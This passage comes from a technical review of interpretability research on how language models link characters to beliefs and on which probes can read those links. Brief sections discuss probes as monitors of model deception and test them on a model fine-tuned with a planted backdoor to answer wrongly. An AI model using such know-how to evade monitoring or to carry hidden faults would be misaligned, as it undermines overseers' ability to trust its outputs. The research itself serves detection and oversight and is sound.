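This share can't exceed 1, since the model computes its choice from the activations. The probe also computes its output from the activations, so that output can't contain more information about V than they do. If the probe's output contains more information about V than the model's choice does, the model must be leaving some of that information unused.

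The comparison with 2 percent makes the probe look more impressive than it is. Only two of the words occur in each text, so a probe that detects them and guesses would score 50 percent. The question always asks for the first value, so the probe could do well by picking the word that appears first or, when the model wrongly gives the second value, by picking the word the model did not choose. The result shows that the last layer still contains useful information about the text, but it is weaker evidence that the layer still links each key to its value.

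A probe may get most of its signal from parts of its direction that don't influence the model, even when the direction as a whole does. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined such a probe, which separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe-only features affected the probe's score much more than the shared features did.

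Whether directions that can read a concept can also control a model's output depends partly on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could often read which broader category a concept belongs to from Qwen3 14B, but the same directions had little control over the words it predicted. In two smaller Llama models, linear methods did relatively well at both, so the result of a causal test on one model may not hold for a probe on another.

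### Pictures, the past and hypothetical cases

The router for belief may not be specific to belief. In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked for a router in other contexts where an object can have a different colour, such as a painting, the past or a hypothetical situation. They learned eight directions for one type of context and applied them unchanged to the others. The transfer index subtracts the effect of random directions and then divides by the effect on the original type:

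| Model | Transfer index between types of context |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 |

The researchers had decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three models passed, two of them narrowly. Directions learned from paintings transferred less well than the others.

The sharing is compatible with separate routers for belief and reality, because the transfer tests compare contexts that all depart from reality, while the separation is between one of these contexts and reality. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that it is still open whether the routers for two such contexts can be told apart when compared directly. If they can't, the router might represent only "not the real colour". That would be enough for a text with one belief, but not for one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and a painting shows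 it as yellow.

### Heads that detect an outdated representation

Sahin and colleagues found a similarly general signal for beliefs that a model has to infer. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and after she leaves, its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. A second version replaces Alice with a photographer who takes a picture before or after the truck moves. The third is a short Python program in which a later change to a list a also changes b if b is another name for the same list, but not if b is a copy.

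The main test distinguishes attention heads that carry the answer from heads that signal an outdated belief. In one story, Alice doesn't see the truck leave Elm Avenue, and in the other, she sees it move there. She would look for it on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from one story into the other. If the head carries the answer, this should change nothing, because both stories have the same answer. If it signals an outdated belief, the copy should move the model towards the other location, which is wrong in both stories.

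In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. In a second test, which changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date, the important heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two patterns of effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the pattern when both changed at once, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each pattern alone. Gemma-2-27B-it showed a similar division.

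The divergence heads for beliefs were largely the same as those for photographs and code. The correlation between their effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.87 for beliefs and code. Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of these heads in Qwen, using directions from each type of task. The table gives the effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction:

| Task | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
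|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

Directions from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Applying the same directions to the wrong attention heads had almost no effect. Transfer to photographs and code was much weaker, so the signal is only partly shared. But if a probe reads this signal, its output could suggest that Alice is wrong when it detects only that something is out of date, and the output would be the same for an outdated photograph.

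The signal may also be coarser than a belief. In other programs, Sahin and colleagues asked about unchanged elements of a copied list as well as a changed one. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a copy, and hardly at all on whether the requested element differed from the original. If the same is true of stories, the signal could mark Alice as out of date even about things that nobody has moved. The stories in this study each follow a single object, so they can't test this.

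The divergence signal and the routers both help select a value before the model retrieves it, and both work for representations other than beliefs. They look different, though they may be parts of one mechanism. Sahin and colleagues could move attention towards the old or the current location by adding or subtracting one direction, whereas the routers for belief and reality are nearly perpendicular. The texts in the router experiments also state the belief outright, while in the divergence experiments the model must infer it. Looking for both signals in the same model and texts would settle whether they are parts of one mechanism.

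### Belief heads

Experiments on facts learned in training also suggest that models use separate components to report a belief and to report reality. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models. The system told models that a person held a false belief about a fact, such as James believing that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then had to say where James thinks the final is (Los Angeles) or where it really is (New Jersey).

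Mechanist ranked attention heads by how sensitive the model's score for the right answer was to their weights, then set the output of the leading heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, one head in layer 4 was especially important for James's belief, and three later heads for the real location:

| Heads removed | Correct about the belief (%) | Correct about reality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 34 | 71 |
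| Three later heads | 100 | 21 |

Neither intervention much reduced the model's general ability to predict text. Wang and colleagues call the first kind attributed-belief heads and the second personal-belief heads. The second name is confusing because the task is to give the fact despite someone else's stated belief. OLMo and Qwen2.5 had similar heads, though in the larger models the ability to keep to the fact was spread over many more heads.

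The model chose between two answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Scores of 34 and 21 percent mean that it now preferred the wrong answer, as it did when the researchers removed a router. The heads seem to affect which of the two available answers the model chooses.

These heads may not be doing anything specific to belief, however. Los Angeles is in the prompt, while New Jersey comes from training. A head that copies answers from the prompt would help with questions about James, and one that promotes facts learned in training would help with questions about reality. The cup texts are the better test of how a model separates belief from truth, because both colours are in the prompt.

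### Belief or Anna's belief?

None of these experiments shows how a model separates one agent's false belief from another's. The texts about cups and colours have one believer each, apart from preliminary tests of second-order beliefs. Each World Cup prompt names one person (James, Mary or "I"). In the story about the food truck, the owner knows where it is, but the model is not asked what he believes. In every case the model can succeed by choosing between "believed" and "true", or between "old" and "current", without keeping track of whose belief it is.

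The text about Carol comes closest to testing binding. To infer her belief, the model has to connect her to the painter she saw and that painter to a colour. Changing which painter she saw nearly always changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer, so the model does make these connections. But the text has no second observer who saw the other painter, and the routing experiments used the simpler texts that state the belief outright.

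The router tests don't show whether a router depends on the believer's name either. As described, the method requires the anchor to mention a different object and a different colour, but not a different person. Sahin and colleagues propose distinguishing Alice's stored values from Bob's in future work.

One possibility is that a router selects belief over reality and a lookback uses the agent's ordering ID to find the right belief. This would fit what Prakash and colleagues found in CausalToM, where the agent has a separate reference. Another possibility is that each agent has its own router.

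The original cup story could distinguish these possibilities. Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is red, and it is really green. A model would normally complete "The cup is" with "green". A researcher could copy in the belief router from an anchor that states Anna's belief about a yellow bowl, then repeat the test with an anchor about Ben:

| What the router specifies | Answer with Anna's anchor | Answer with Ben's anchor |
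|---|---|---|
| The named agent's belief | Blue | Red |
| The first belief in the text | Blue | Blue |
| A belief, but not whose | Blue or red | Blue or red, in the same proportions |

Ben's sentence should come first in half the texts, as when training a probe, in case the model tends to use the first or last belief. If the router specifies only "a belief", a probe that reads it could detect that the model is about to report someone's belief, but it would also have to read the agent's reference to tell whether the belief is Anna's or Ben's.

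## Which bindings can a probe read, and which can it not?

Whether a probe can read the link between Anna and blue depends on how the model encodes it. If the model only adds the vectors for names and colours, the link is lost and no probe can recover it. If the model multiplies them, a linear probe can read the link, but it needs separate weights for each name. If the model gives the words "Anna" and "blue" matching indices, a linear probe can't test whether the indices match, however much data it has, but a readout that multiplies the two words' activations can. Language models rely heavily on such indices, so the choice of readout matters a great deal for belief probes.

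### When names and colours are only added

If a model summarised the cup story by adding the vectors for Anna, blue, Ben and red, the sum would be the same after the swap. A probe reading that sum would have to give the same answer for both stories, whether it was linear or a large neural network.

Some summaries of a model's activations lose links in this way even though the activations contain them. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests a summary that other researchers have proposed for monitoring AI systems. It describes the activations at a token as a sum of at most 16 directions, each associated with a word in the model's vocabulary. This summary might look the same whether a model intends to deceive its user or the user intends to deceive the model.

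Their test sentences describe, for example, a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor, in several grammatical constructions. Linear probes had to work out who acted on whom from the activations at the end of the sentence. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where chance is 50:

| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
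| Word directions only | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |
| The same number of random directions | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Everything except the word directions | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |

Dawlah and colleagues also tried quadratic probes, which multiply activations together, but these still did worse on the word directions than on random ones. A better probe would probably not have helped, because the summary had lost most of the information, which was still elsewhere in the same vector.

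### When names multiply colours

Smolensky's tensor product stores the story as a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each colour. To test for "Anna, blue", a probe can compute

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ Tᵢⱼ

where T is the grid, a is the vector for Anna and c is the vector for blue. The products aᵢcⱼ are fixed numbers, so s is a weighted sum of the grid's entries, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. With the simple vectors from the cup example, the probe just reads the cell for Anna and blue.

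These weights don't work for Ben, because they pick out Anna's row. A linear probe for Ben's belief needs the products bᵢcⱼ, where b is Ben's vector, so the researcher has to fit a separate probe for each name.

A real model probably doesn't lay out the grid so neatly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, suppose the activations are a linear transformation of the grid, h = W·vec(T) + k, where vec(T) lists the grid's entries in a single column and k is a constant vector. A single linear probe can then approximately undo W and pick out a row, because both steps are linear.

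They tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the formula to the activations at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, then used it to calculate the weights of probes for the subject, the verb and the object. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The formula explained more than 60 percent of the variation in each model's activations, and the rest may have some other structure.

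Three probes were enough here because every sentence has the same three roles. If each person in a story is a separate role, covering a list of 100 names would take 100 probes.

Those probes have much in common, though, and one readout can replace them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed this with OthelloGPT, a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encode whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces, or holds one of the opponent's. Reading this with ordinary linear probes takes 192 directions, one for each square and state.

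Lee and colleagues trained a single readout instead. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map M that turns the activations h into a grid B:

s = rᵀBf, where B = M(h)

This readout matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many parameters. The 192 separate directions could also be calculated almost exactly from a full-size version of it. When the researchers used it to change a square's state in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board almost without error.

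A belief probe of this kind would replace squares with agents and states with colours. Adding an agent would then require training only one new vector r. But a story can introduce any agent, whereas an Othello board has the same 64 squares in every game.

Dawlah and colleagues argue that reading a role from a product code requires a probe that multiplies activations. That is true if the probe must also get the name from the activations. If the researcher chooses the name in advance, its vector becomes part of the probe's weights, and a weighted sum of the activations is enough.

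The rows of such a grid may also stand for something other than names. In the lists of characters that Bogdan and Lindsey studied, a linear probe can read "the previous character is brave" from one token. Concluding that Alice is brave also requires knowing that Alice was the previous character.

### When words carry matching indices

Binding IDs and ordering IDs spread the link over two words. In the original story, "Anna" and "blue" carry index 1, and "Ben" and "red" carry index 2. After the swap, "blue" carries index 2 and "red" carries index 1. Nothing at "blue" identifies Anna, so a probe has to read both words and check whether their indices match.

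Suppose the researcher puts Ben's sentence first in half the stories so that the probe can't rely on order. Then all four combinations of indices at "Anna" and "blue" occur, and Anna believes the cup is blue in two of them.

Now join the activations x at "Anna" and y at "blue" into one long vector and give it to a linear probe. Its score is

s = w·x + v·y + b

Let p₁ be the value of w·x when "Anna" carries index 1, and p₂ its value when she carries index 2. Let q₁ and q₂ be the corresponding values of v·y for "blue". The probe should give a positive score when the indices match and a negative score when they don't:

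| Index at "Anna" | Index at "blue" | Required score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | p₁ + q₁ + b > 0 |
| 2 | 2 | p₂ + q₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 2 | p₁ + q₂ + b < 0 |
| 2 | 1 | p₂ + q₁ + b < 0 |

Adding the first two inequalities shows that p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂ + 2b is positive, and adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. The same contradiction limited linear probes on Noor's stories.

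The proof holds for vectors of any length and any choice of index vectors, so a larger model or more training data would not help. If the four cases are equally common, the highest possible accuracy is again 75 percent. Logistic regression would not reach it, because its best fit gives each case a probability of one half.

Comparing the scores of "Anna, blue" and "Anna, red" and choosing the higher one doesn't help either, because w·x is the same in both scores and cancels out. The probe's choice depends only on the two colour words, so it picks the same colour for Anna and Ben, and is right about exactly one of them when the two people disagree about the cup.

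The proof applies only if indices are the only link between a name and its attribute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that some models also store information about the name at the attribute. If the activations at "blue" identify Anna directly, a linear probe on that word can read the link.

### Readouts that multiply

A bilinear readout multiplies entries of x by entries of y before it adds them up:

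s = xᵀMy

If index 1 is (1, 0), index 2 is (0, 1), and M is the identity matrix, then s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. This is 1 if the indices match and 0 if they don't, so a threshold of one half separates the cases perfectly. The model doesn't have to use the same vectors for names as for colours, since M can map one set to the other. With more people, the same method works as long as no index vector is a weighted sum of the others.

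The activations at each word also contain its content, such as the name Anna or the colour blue. If x = f + e and y = g + i, where f and g are the contents and e and i the indices, the score has four parts:

s = fᵀMg + fᵀMi + eᵀMg + eᵀMi

Only the last part tests the match. The researcher therefore needs a matrix M that is unaffected by the contents. Otherwise, the probe may rank "Anna, blue" above "Anna, red" because of the words themselves.

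Attention also uses a bilinear match test on the activations at two tokens, since the product of a query and a key is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) builds on this to describe attention as a soft way of retrieving a value by its role. Dhayalkar argues that retrieval works best when the keys are close to perpendicular and attention falls on few tokens, and that other stored items interfere when these conditions fail. The argument is conceptual, but it gives a good reason to try bilinear probes, because they should be able to read a link that attention can use.

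Experiments on images support this. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. From the middle layers onwards, quadratic probes of the form xᵀMy clearly beat linear ones. The best was 90.2 percent accurate, compared with 72.6 percent for always answering "different". The advantage depended on how the network was trained, and the best accuracy was only 76.3 percent in a network trained to fill in missing patches.

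A researcher can also read the two indices separately and then compare them, which is the step a linear probe lacks. Li and colleagues tried something similar by assigning each patch to an object and then comparing the assignments. This was less accurate than comparing the activations directly, probably because forcing each patch into a category discards information.

### Measuring how much of the link a probe reads

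A linear probe can seem to read links when it reads only the things they connect. Huang and colleagues separate the two with information theory. In their images of coloured shapes, F records which colours and shapes occur, and O records which objects occur, such as a red square. If Z is the model's representation, the information it contains about binding beyond the features is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

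They estimate both terms on the right from the losses of trained probes. Dividing the result by the total uncertainty about the objects once the features are known gives the share of the binding that a probe recovers:

| Readout | Input | Binding recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 0.8 |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 37.9 |
| Deep neural network | Summary token | 42.4 |
| Attention followed by a quadratic step | All image patches | 94.1 |

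When naming objects, the linear probe avoided 37.4 percent of the errors made by always answering that an object is absent. It recovered 5.7 bits of information about the objects, but 5.4 of those bits came from knowing which colours and shapes were in the image, and only 0.3 came from knowing which colour went with which shape.

The same measure works for the cup story. The features are the two people and the two colours, and the "objects" are pairs such as "Anna, blue". The original story and its swapped twin have the same features. If both are equally likely, the link between people and colours is worth exactly one bit. For a probe that is right with probability p, and equally confident every time, the information recovered is

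1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero at 50 percent accuracy, 0.19 bits at 75 percent, and 0.53 bits at 90 percent. A linear probe could score at most 75 percent on the matching task, which is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy but corresponds to less than a fifth of the information about the link.

A probe's loss can't fall below the true uncertainty that remains given the activations, so a weak probe underestimates how much information about the objects the activations contain. Huang and colleagues also prove that the binding information in all of a layer's activations together can't increase from one layer to the next. Yet the protagonist's belief in the BigToM stories became readable only in the middle layers. Since those layers can't have added information about the story, they must have moved it to the token being probed or turned it into a form that the probe could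 read.

### How propositional probes work

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a bilinear readout that turns a model's activations on a text into a list of simple facts, such as that Carol lives in Italy. Each text gives the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, making six facts in total. They worked mainly with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

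The first component is a set of domain probes, one each for names, countries, foods and occupations. For every word on its list, a domain probe stores the average layer 20 activations at the word's token, minus the average over all the words. It then takes the dot product of a new token's activations with each stored vector and returns the word with the highest product, or nothing if all the products are below a threshold. These probes are linear, and they recognise individual words but do not link them to each other.

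The second component is a binding matrix, which tests whether two tokens belong together. To find it, Feng and colleagues start with a short text in which John lives in Spain and Mary lives in Singapore. They move the two people's binding IDs to their midpoint and do the same for the two countries. The model then no longer matches each person to the right country, and gives the correct country a probability of one half on average.

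They then look for changes that restore the links. They add a vector x to the activations at "John" and subtract it at "Mary", and add a vector y at "Spain" and subtract it at "Singapore". If x and y point in directions that the model treats as matching, John goes with Spain again and the right answers become more likely. For small changes, the average probability of the right answer is roughly

F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

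Changing the people alone has no effect, because the countries still have identical IDs, and the same is true of changing only the countries. This is why the formula has no separate terms for x and y. The matrix H is what remains when we differentiate F once with respect to x and once with respect to y:

H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

Feng and colleagues calculate these second derivatives from the model and average them over 20 texts. They chose this over fitting a matrix to examples of linked and unlinked words because they expected a fitted matrix to capture only the IDs in its training texts. The derivatives measure how the model would respond to any small change, including changes towards IDs that a text about two people never uses.

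They keep the 50 most influential of the 5,120 directions in H. If U contains these directions and S their strengths, the similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

where z_s and z_t are the activations at the two tokens in layer 15. This is a bilinear readout with M = US²Uᵀ.

The last component is a simple lookup. The name probe finds all the names in the text, and the other domain probes find the countries, foods and occupations. For each country, food or occupation, the lookup picks the name with the highest similarity and outputs the pair as a fact.

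Feng and colleagues tested the 50 directions with an interchange intervention on texts about three people. Swapping only the activations' components along these directions between two people made the model swap their countries, even when one of them was the third person in the text. When the directions came from distributed alignment search, also on texts about two people, the swap worked between the first and second people but not between the second and third.

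### Results on stories and in Spanish

The training texts all follow one template with short sentences. For a harder test, Feng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite such texts as stories and then translate these into Spanish. They compared the probes with the probed model's answers to questions about each person. The overlap score is the number of facts in both the reported and the correct list, divided by the number in either list.

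| Texts | Probes: all six facts right (%) | Probes: overlap | Model's answers: all six right (%) | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55 | 0.90 | 93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.78 |

Feng and colleagues note that guessing the words at random would score close to zero. A better baseline for binding is a probe that recognises every word but can't link them. If it assigns all six attributes to the same person, it gets three facts right and three wrong. Its list and the correct list then share three of nine distinct facts, an overlap of 0.33. The probe relies on the binding matrix to link attributes to people. When the researchers replaced the matrix with 50 random directions, the overlap on the template texts was also 0.33, and no list was completely right. With directions from distributed alignment search, the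 overlap was 0.35.

Many of the errors on stories came from the domain probes. On English stories, they identified exactly the right names in 99 percent of texts, the right countries in 92 percent, the right occupations in 88 percent and the right foods in 85 percent. If these errors are independent, the probes would get all the words right in about 68 percent of stories. Errors in linking would then account for the remaining 13 points of error. In Spanish, the food probe was right in only 58 percent of texts.

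### Reading the right link when the model answers wrongly

Feng and colleagues also tested the probes in three settings where the model's answers contradict the text. In the first, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault (a backdoor).

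| Texts | Probes: all six facts right (%) | Probes: overlap | Model's answers: all six right (%) | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, with the instruction | 98 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Stories, with the instruction | 55 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, with the instruction | 24 | 0.76 | 6 | 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, after fine-tuning | 9 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.00 |

The instruction made the model's answers far less accurate but barely affected the probes. It changed what the model said about Carol, but not which country the model had linked to her. After fine-tuning, the probes were still far more accurate than the answers, but the share of lists they got completely right fell from 26 to 9 percent, so fine-tuning changed the activations as well as the answers.

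The third setting is gender bias. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. The model tends to follow the stereotype and call the CEO male. The probe checks whether "CEO" is more similar to "male" or to "female". It was much less biased than the model's answers, but it still did better on texts that fit the stereotype. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model links words and how it answers questions.

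Using the same set-up, Dai and colleagues later took the approach of reading an index first and comparing it afterwards. They used a linear readout to get the person's number, such as "second entity", from the activations at the word for the gender. The readout was right 95 percent of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94 percent when it didn't, better than the average accuracies reported for the propositional probes. It yields a number, so the researcher still has to work out who the second entity is.

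These results are encouraging for belief probes, because a probe is most useful when it is right and the model's answer is wrong. But all three tests concern facts that are explicit in the text.

### Where propositional probes fall short

The probes cover only 60 first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. A domain probe can't output a word that isn't on its list. The binding matrix contains no names, so in principle it could link a new person to a country, but only if the name probe has identified the person.

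Nearly all the tests involve two people. With three, the similarity score did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third, even though exchanging the same 50 directions between them worked. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of these directions are unrelated to binding, which would add noise to the score without harming the exchange.

The score also depends partly on the order in which the text gives the countries. The probes did well when the text named both people and then gave their countries in the same order, but struggled when the second person's country came first, as in a text that introduces Alice and Bob and then places the latter in Germany and the former in France. On these reversed texts, the propositional probes got both countries right 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random assignment and zero for a probe that relied only on order. In most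 of the failures they assigned both countries to the same person, and forcing them to choose different people raised the score to 76 percent. The same correction can't be used for beliefs, because two people can believe the same thing.

Filler text between a name and its country made no difference. A second model, Llama-2-13B-chat, gave similar results, but both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 from 2023, so the tests cover only one family of older models.

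### What a version for beliefs would need

Propositional probes infer the relation from the type of word, so they treat any country as the place where someone lives. This fails for the cup, because "blue", "red" and "green" are all colours, but the text states two as beliefs and one as the truth. A belief probe therefore needs an extra component to detect whether a colour comes from a statement of belief. A linear probe at the colour word can do this for beliefs that the text states outright, and did so with perfect accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

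The probe must also link the colour to both an agent and an object. Suppose Anna has beliefs about a cup and a bowl, and Ben does too. Prakash and colleagues found separate references to the agent and the object at the value in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so a readout could add two match tests:

s = x_agentᵀM₁y + x_objectᵀM₂y

Here x_agent, x_object and y are the activations at the agent, the object and the colour. If each test gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 1.5 on their sum accepts the colour only when both match. A probe can also multiply all three vectors together. Lee and colleagues did this for Othello with separate vectors for rows, columns and states, and accuracy remained close to perfect.

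The lookup would also need to change, because it assigns each value to exactly one name. If the text says that Anna and Carla both believe the cup is blue, the lookup will assign blue to only one of them. A threshold on the similarity score would allow a colour to match several names, or none if nobody in the story believes the cup is that colour.

Researchers could use the same second derivatives to find the new matrices. They would erase the difference between Anna's and Ben's IDs, ask what colour Anna believes the cup is, and measure which changes restore the right answer. To find the matrix for objects, they would instead erase the difference between the cup's and the bowl's IDs.

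Beliefs that the model has to infer are harder to read, because the model may not infer them until it reaches a question. When the model answered questions in CausalToM, the final token first held a reference to the answer's position, and only later the answer. Before the answer appears there, a bilinear readout that compares the final token with each drink in the story might identify the right one, because it would test the same match that the model uses to retrieve its answer.

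## What does a probe report when the model itself confuses who believes what?

When a model wrongly links Anna to red, an accurate probe reports red, and a researcher who scores the probe against the story counts this as the probe's error. Scoring against the model's answers avoids this mistake but can also misjudge the probe, because a model can link Anna to the right color and still answer wrongly.

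### Four cases

Suppose a model reads 100 versions of the cup story, and Anna believes the cup is blue in all of them. The model links both colours to the right people in 80 versions and swaps them in 20. The probe reads the model's link correctly 90 percent of the time, whether or not that link is right, and otherwise reports Ben's colour for Anna or the reverse:

| Model links Anna to | Probe reports | Number of stories | Matches the story? | Matches the model? |
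|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 72 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue | Red | 8 | No | No |
| Red | Red | 18 | No | Yes |
| Red | Blue | 2 | Yes | No |

The probe's answers match the story 74 percent of the time and the model's own representation 90 percent of the time. In 18 of its 26 apparent errors, the probe accurately reports the model's confusion about who believes what. In the two stories in the last row, the probe matches the story only because it misread a link that was already wrong in the model.

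In general, if the model binds correctly with probability m and the probe reads the link correctly with probability f, the probe's accuracy against the story is

mf + (1 − m)(1 − f)

A perfect reader has f = 1 and scores exactly m. A probe can score higher than m if the activations also store the correct link elsewhere, or if the probe can predict the answer from the words and their order. For example, propositional probes were more accurate than the model's answers when an instruction made the model answer wrongly.

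A researcher can't directly observe which belief the model has linked to which character, so the usual substitute is the model's answer to a question about a character's belief. A probe can then be scored against labels from the story or from the model's answers. These labels differ only where the model answers wrongly, so the two scores can differ by at most the model's error rate. If a model answers 97 percent of questions correctly, that is at most 3 points. Mistral was right on only 33 percent of the BigToM stories in which the character doesn't see a change, so a probe's scores on those stories could differ by up to 67 points.

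A probe's agreement with the model's answers can also be misleading. If the probe and the model both tend to pick the colour mentioned last, they will often agree even though neither tracks who believes what. We need to know what kinds of mistake the model makes before we can interpret agreement.

### Copying the latest value

Only some wrong answers are binding errors. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts a wrong answer about an object in an image as misbinding only if it fits another object of the same class. By that rule, "red" for Anna is misbinding because Ben is the one who believes the cup is red. "Green" is the cup's true colour, so it suggests that the model reported the actual colour instead of Anna's belief. "Yellow" is not misbinding either, because it occurs nowhere in the story.

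Karim and colleagues made a similar distinction for their texts about two keys. When the model erred, it either gave the wrong word from the list of possible values or gave no word from the list. Wrong words from the list made up 65 to 100 percent of errors, depending on the model and the amount of filler.

With 1,024 filler tokens after each value, Qwen2.5-3B got all 400 questions about the first key wrong. Guessing between the two values would have given about 200 correct answers, so the model had not simply lost track of which value belonged to which key. Karim and colleagues attribute many of these errors to a bias towards the most recent value. When they restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens near the question, the model got 399 of 400 right.

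In a harder version, one key takes three values in turn and the model must give the first. Every model eventually failed as the filler grew longer. The equivalent for beliefs would be a story in which Anna changes her mind twice and the model must identify what she believed at the start.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* measures the same bias in stories about beliefs. Two people paint a cup in turn, an observer sees only one of them do it, and the model has to say what colour the observer believes the cup is. The order gap is the difference in accuracy between stories in which the observer saw the second painter and stories in which the observer saw the first.

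Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87, with a gap of 0.28 between the two orders. Assuming the orders were equally common, it was right almost every time when the observer saw the last painter and about 73 percent of the time when the observer saw the first. Pythia-2.8b relied more on recency, and its accuracy halved when the observer saw the first painter. Falcon3-3B was unreliable but showed no clear preference for the last colour. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors.

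After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again scored 0.87, but the order no longer mattered. The same accuracy can therefore come from very different behaviour. The gap between orders was even larger, at 0.6 to 0.7, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a test about where one character thinks another believes an object is. It scored only 0.57 to 0.65, and its answers depended mostly on position.

### Falling back on reality

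A model can also give the true value instead of the believed one. In another test from the same study, Ben has a false belief about a cup's colour, Anna knows the truth, and the model is asked what Anna thinks Ben believes. A 3-billion-parameter model was right 28 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to give the true one. It scored 94 percent when the text mentioned only one colour and it could answer by copying that colour.

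Ordinary false-belief stories are hard for many small models too. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The passages vary which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so a preference for either position doesn't help.

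The models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best models reached 74.5 percent, and people reached 82.7 percent. Only 14 models gave answers that clearly depended on whether the character was present. A probe that accurately read the beliefs these models attribute would often score poorly when graded against the story.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' answers, which leaned more towards the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". A researcher who uses a model's answers as probe labels could therefore get different labels for the same story.

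### Swaps and capacity

We might expect more swaps as a story gets more crowded, because models lose track of exact positions in the middle of long lists of entities. Steele and colleagues tested whether the same happens when a single object has several colours at once, such as one in reality, one in a painting and one in someone's belief.

Scores did not fall steadily as the number of colours increased. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95 with one colour, 0.93 with two, 0.85 with three and about 0.9 with four. Falcon3-3B scored lower but was similarly stable. Pythia-2.8b was at chance, so its results can't show whether more colours lower the score.

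Larger models made no swaps in a related test with up to eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. They did worse when they had to work out the painted colours from a rule. With eight objects, the strongest models then scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and Llama-8B scored 0.31. Swaps are therefore mainly a problem for weaker models when values are stated, but stories that leave beliefs to be inferred are harder. These tests vary the context in which a colour holds, not the person who believes it, so they don't measure how often a model would swap several people's beliefs about one cup.

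### When the story changes

So far we have assumed that the model has linked each person to a belief by the time the probe reads its activations, which may be false when a story changes what someone believes. In the texts about boxes that Tang and colleagues used, the activations at the final token encode the contents of the box in question but little about the others, so the model doesn't consistently store the whole current state in one place.

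If the model applied the changes one after another as the final token passed through the layers, a probe should be able to read the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. In CodeLlama-13B, both became readable in about the same layers, so the model seems to collect the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question.

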